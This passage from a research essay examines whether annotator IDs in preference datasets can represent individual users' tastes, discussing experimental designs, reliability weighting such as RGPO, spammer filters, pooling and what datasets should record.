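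Chance could explain most of the variation in how much users benefited from having their own history instead of a random one. The gains had a standard deviation of 32 points across users, but with only about five test articles per user, chance would produce a standard deviation of 29 points even if everyone benefited equally.

The problem with sorting news also arises in preference data whenever annotators have judged different pairs. On TL;DR, researchers could avoid it by swapping labels only between annotators who judged the same pair, which limits the test to the shared pairs. On PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, researchers would have to match participants by topic.

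### The same people under two sets of guidelines

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come closest to this design because they held people's goals fixed while changing the question or the training. In another experiment, they displayed a calculated score for each path, and people's choices closely followed whichever standard the score measured. But like Röttger and colleagues and Kern and colleagues, they compared different groups of people. Such comparisons show that instructions affect labels on average, but they can't show which people's labels change.

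Giving the same person both versions would show this. Suppose Ines judges 50 pairs like the one about the dog after being told to pick the more helpful answer, and 50 similar pairs after being asked "Which answer would you want?" In the earlier example, she would choose the factual answer 73% of the time under the first instruction and 38% under the second. The margin of error on that difference is about 18 points, so the drop would be clear. Tom's rate would rise from 18% to 38%, which is only just detectable. Someone who chose factual answers out of personal preference would choose them about equally often both times.

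Half the participants should start with each version, because people can keep applying a rule after the instructions change, as some of the people whom Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained did.

### New topics and the annotator's own requests

A taste for short answers should appear in questions about both travel and cooking, so one test is whether what a model learns from a user's history helps it with new subjects. In Romanova and colleagues' results, it didn't. When a new article's category appeared in the user's history, showing the model that history raised its accuracy by 9.7 points compared with hiding it. When the category didn't appear there, showing the history lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

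Testing whether an annotator's preference for short responses holds across topics would not settle whether it is a real taste or a way to save reading. Someone may want brief recipes but long medical explanations, so a real taste can fail to carry over. An annotator who always picks the shorter response to save reading will do so on any topic. Asking annotators to edit a long answer can separate the two, because someone who likes short answers will cut it, while someone who wants to save effort will probably leave it alone.

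The most direct test would study the same people both as paid annotators and as end users. Chouldechova and Mease had paid assessors judge both their own searches and other people's, and the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own old questions. Neither study observed its participants in unpaid use.

A full version could recruit annotators who already use a chatbot and agree to let it occasionally offer them two answers. Researchers would fit each person's weights to their paid labels, then predict the person's private choices twice, once with those weights and once with another annotator's. If the two predictions differ on 30% of choices, researchers would need about 460 choices to measure how much more accurate a person's own weights are, to within 5 percentage points. Forty-six people making ten choices each could provide that many, although differences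 between people would widen the margin of error somewhat.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

Researchers who can't collect new data can give less weight to annotators who seem unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, RGPO, which builds on Dawid and Skene's 1979 model. RGPO assumes that every pair has one true answer (A is better, B is better, or they tie). It alternates between estimating the true answers from the votes and estimating how often each annotator gives each label for each true answer. An annotator's reliability is their average rate of giving the estimated true answer.

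RGPO trains on the estimated answers and gives more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agree. With five equally reliable annotators, a pair gets a weight of 0.88 if they are unanimous and 0.51 if they split three to two.

On MultiPref, RGPO raised a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model's win rate against a 2023 version of GPT-4 from 43.7% to 46.6%. Most other results also improved, though a few fell slightly. These tests measure general quality, so they don't show that RGPO preserves individual tastes. RGPO also discards pairs it considers ties, which made up 29% of pairs on MultiPref, compared with 12% under simple voting. Some of them may be the disputed pairs on which tastes differ.

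The other dataset, HelpSteer2, has no annotator IDs. Huang and colleagues used each label's position in the record instead, and RGPO still improved most results. An improvement therefore doesn't show that the reliability scores describe individual people. On MultiPref, where the IDs are real, the lowest scores belonged mainly to annotators with very few labels.

A larger problem for personalization is that the estimated true answer usually comes from the majority. Suppose most annotators prefer long responses, while one person consistently prefers short ones and matches the estimated answer on 10% of pairs. An annotator who flips a coin matches it on 50%, so RGPO would rate the coin-flipper as more reliable.

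It could even count the careful person's vote as evidence for the answer they reject. Suppose most annotators prefer long answers, but one person consistently prefers short ones and matches the estimated answer on only 10% of pairs. Leaving ties aside, this person votes for the short answer 90% of the time when the estimated truth is the long one, and 10% of the time when it is the short one. Their vote for a short answer therefore counts as evidence for the long one, by 9 to 1. Real datasets contain many pairs on which such a person would agree with everyone else, so the effect would usually be weaker, but it would still work against a consistent minority.

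Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) found this problem in practice in *Balancing Quality and Variation*. They used two datasets to test three filters that judge annotators by their labels. Other checks had already identified 19 spammers among 123 people who rated harmful language and 40 among 207 who answered a survey about crowdwork. On the survey, no filter was more accurate than assuming nobody was a spammer. On the language ratings, two of the filters helped when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4% of annotators.

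Fleisig and colleagues conclude that filters meant to catch spammers work best when they remove fewer than 5% of annotators. Filters that removed more people often removed honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. Most spammers gave labels much like everyone else's, and the recognizable ones tended to repeat one answer rather than answer at random. A spammer who always gives the most common answer can agree with others quite often.

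### Pooling and grouping

Pooling, as in Raj's method PEBS, keeps every annotator but pulls their estimates toward the average. With five ratings per person, PEBS beat a common line for everyone, while separate lines without pooling needed 20 to break even. PEBS still made predictions worse for 28% of participants. Pooling can harm people with unusual habits or tastes and few labels the most, and Raj recommends checking the effect on minorities when their views matter. Pooling also can't distinguish a taste from a habit, since it shrinks both by the same formula.

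Grouping similar annotators can protect a minority by giving it its own model. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) proposes clustering annotators by how often they agree, to model different perspectives on subjective tasks. This requires annotators to label many of the same items. In the earlier screening example, two people with the same taste agreed on 73% of pairs, and two whose tastes differed on a fifth of pairs agreed on 64%. Telling these rates apart takes about 100 shared pairs for every two annotators. A group may also consist of people who misread the guidelines in the same way.

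### Noise models, cost and good-enough predictions

A richer statistical model can remove some artifacts, but not all of them. If a dataset records which response was on the left, a model can estimate each person's habit of picking that side and correct for it. But if everyone worked under the same guidelines throughout, no model can separate a person's reading of them from their taste without further assumptions. Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that a label with no preference behind it needs different treatment from a preference that depends on wording, and that adding noise parameters doesn't distinguish the two. Richer models are useful for analyzing the experiments described here, but they can't replace them.

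Cost is a weaker objection to measuring groups than to measuring individuals. At 30 cents per comparison, 320 repeats pooled across a group cost $96. Twenty repeats from each of PRISM's 1,500 participants would cost $9,000 and still leave each person's rate uncertain by about 20 points, while 320 from each would cost $144,000. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which is enough to find out whether a dataset's labels are mostly stable. They acknowledge that nobody knows the minimum amount of checking needed to improve the data.

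A model that predicts labels well can be good enough, whatever the labels reflect, if its predictions are used only within the annotation project. A company can use them to fill in missing labels or to notice when an annotator's standards have changed, and a researcher can use them to compare how well algorithms learn individual patterns. Predicting labels well is often enough for a single general-purpose model too, because errors average out and many pairs differ clearly in quality. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering out inconsistent labels would improve reward models.

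Accurate predictions are not enough if the model will write answers for the person or for end users like them, as the example of Ines shows. They are also not enough to estimate how much end users differ, or to claim that a dataset represents people's values.

### What a dataset should record

Ghafouri and colleagues ask researchers to repeat items across sessions, include equivalent items in different words, randomize the order and use several items about the same value. Researchers need more information than an annotator's ID to represent a user.

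| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| One ID per person across days, tasks and projects | Testing whether a leaning lasts and carries over |
| The time and session of each label, and where each response appeared on the screen | Separating tiredness and position habits from taste |
| The exact question, the version of the guidelines and any corrections the annotator received | Checking whether labels change with the instructions |
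| Who wrote the request, and whether the annotator had any use for the answer | Separating a person's own wishes from guesses about strangers |
| Some pairs that many annotators judge | Swapping IDs fairly and grouping similar annotators |
| Pay, screening rules and the labels of people who were removed | Estimating which tastes the project filtered out |
| Some choices by the same people about their own requests | Testing directly whether an ID can stand in for a user |

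Researchers often lose or withhold the labels from known spammers. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study and found only two that still had these labels and had several annotators per question.

People's choices about their own requests are the hardest to collect, partly because they can reveal private matters. One solution, used in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, is to have participants extract the questions inside their own ChatGPT accounts. The researchers never uploaded the participants' full conversation histories.
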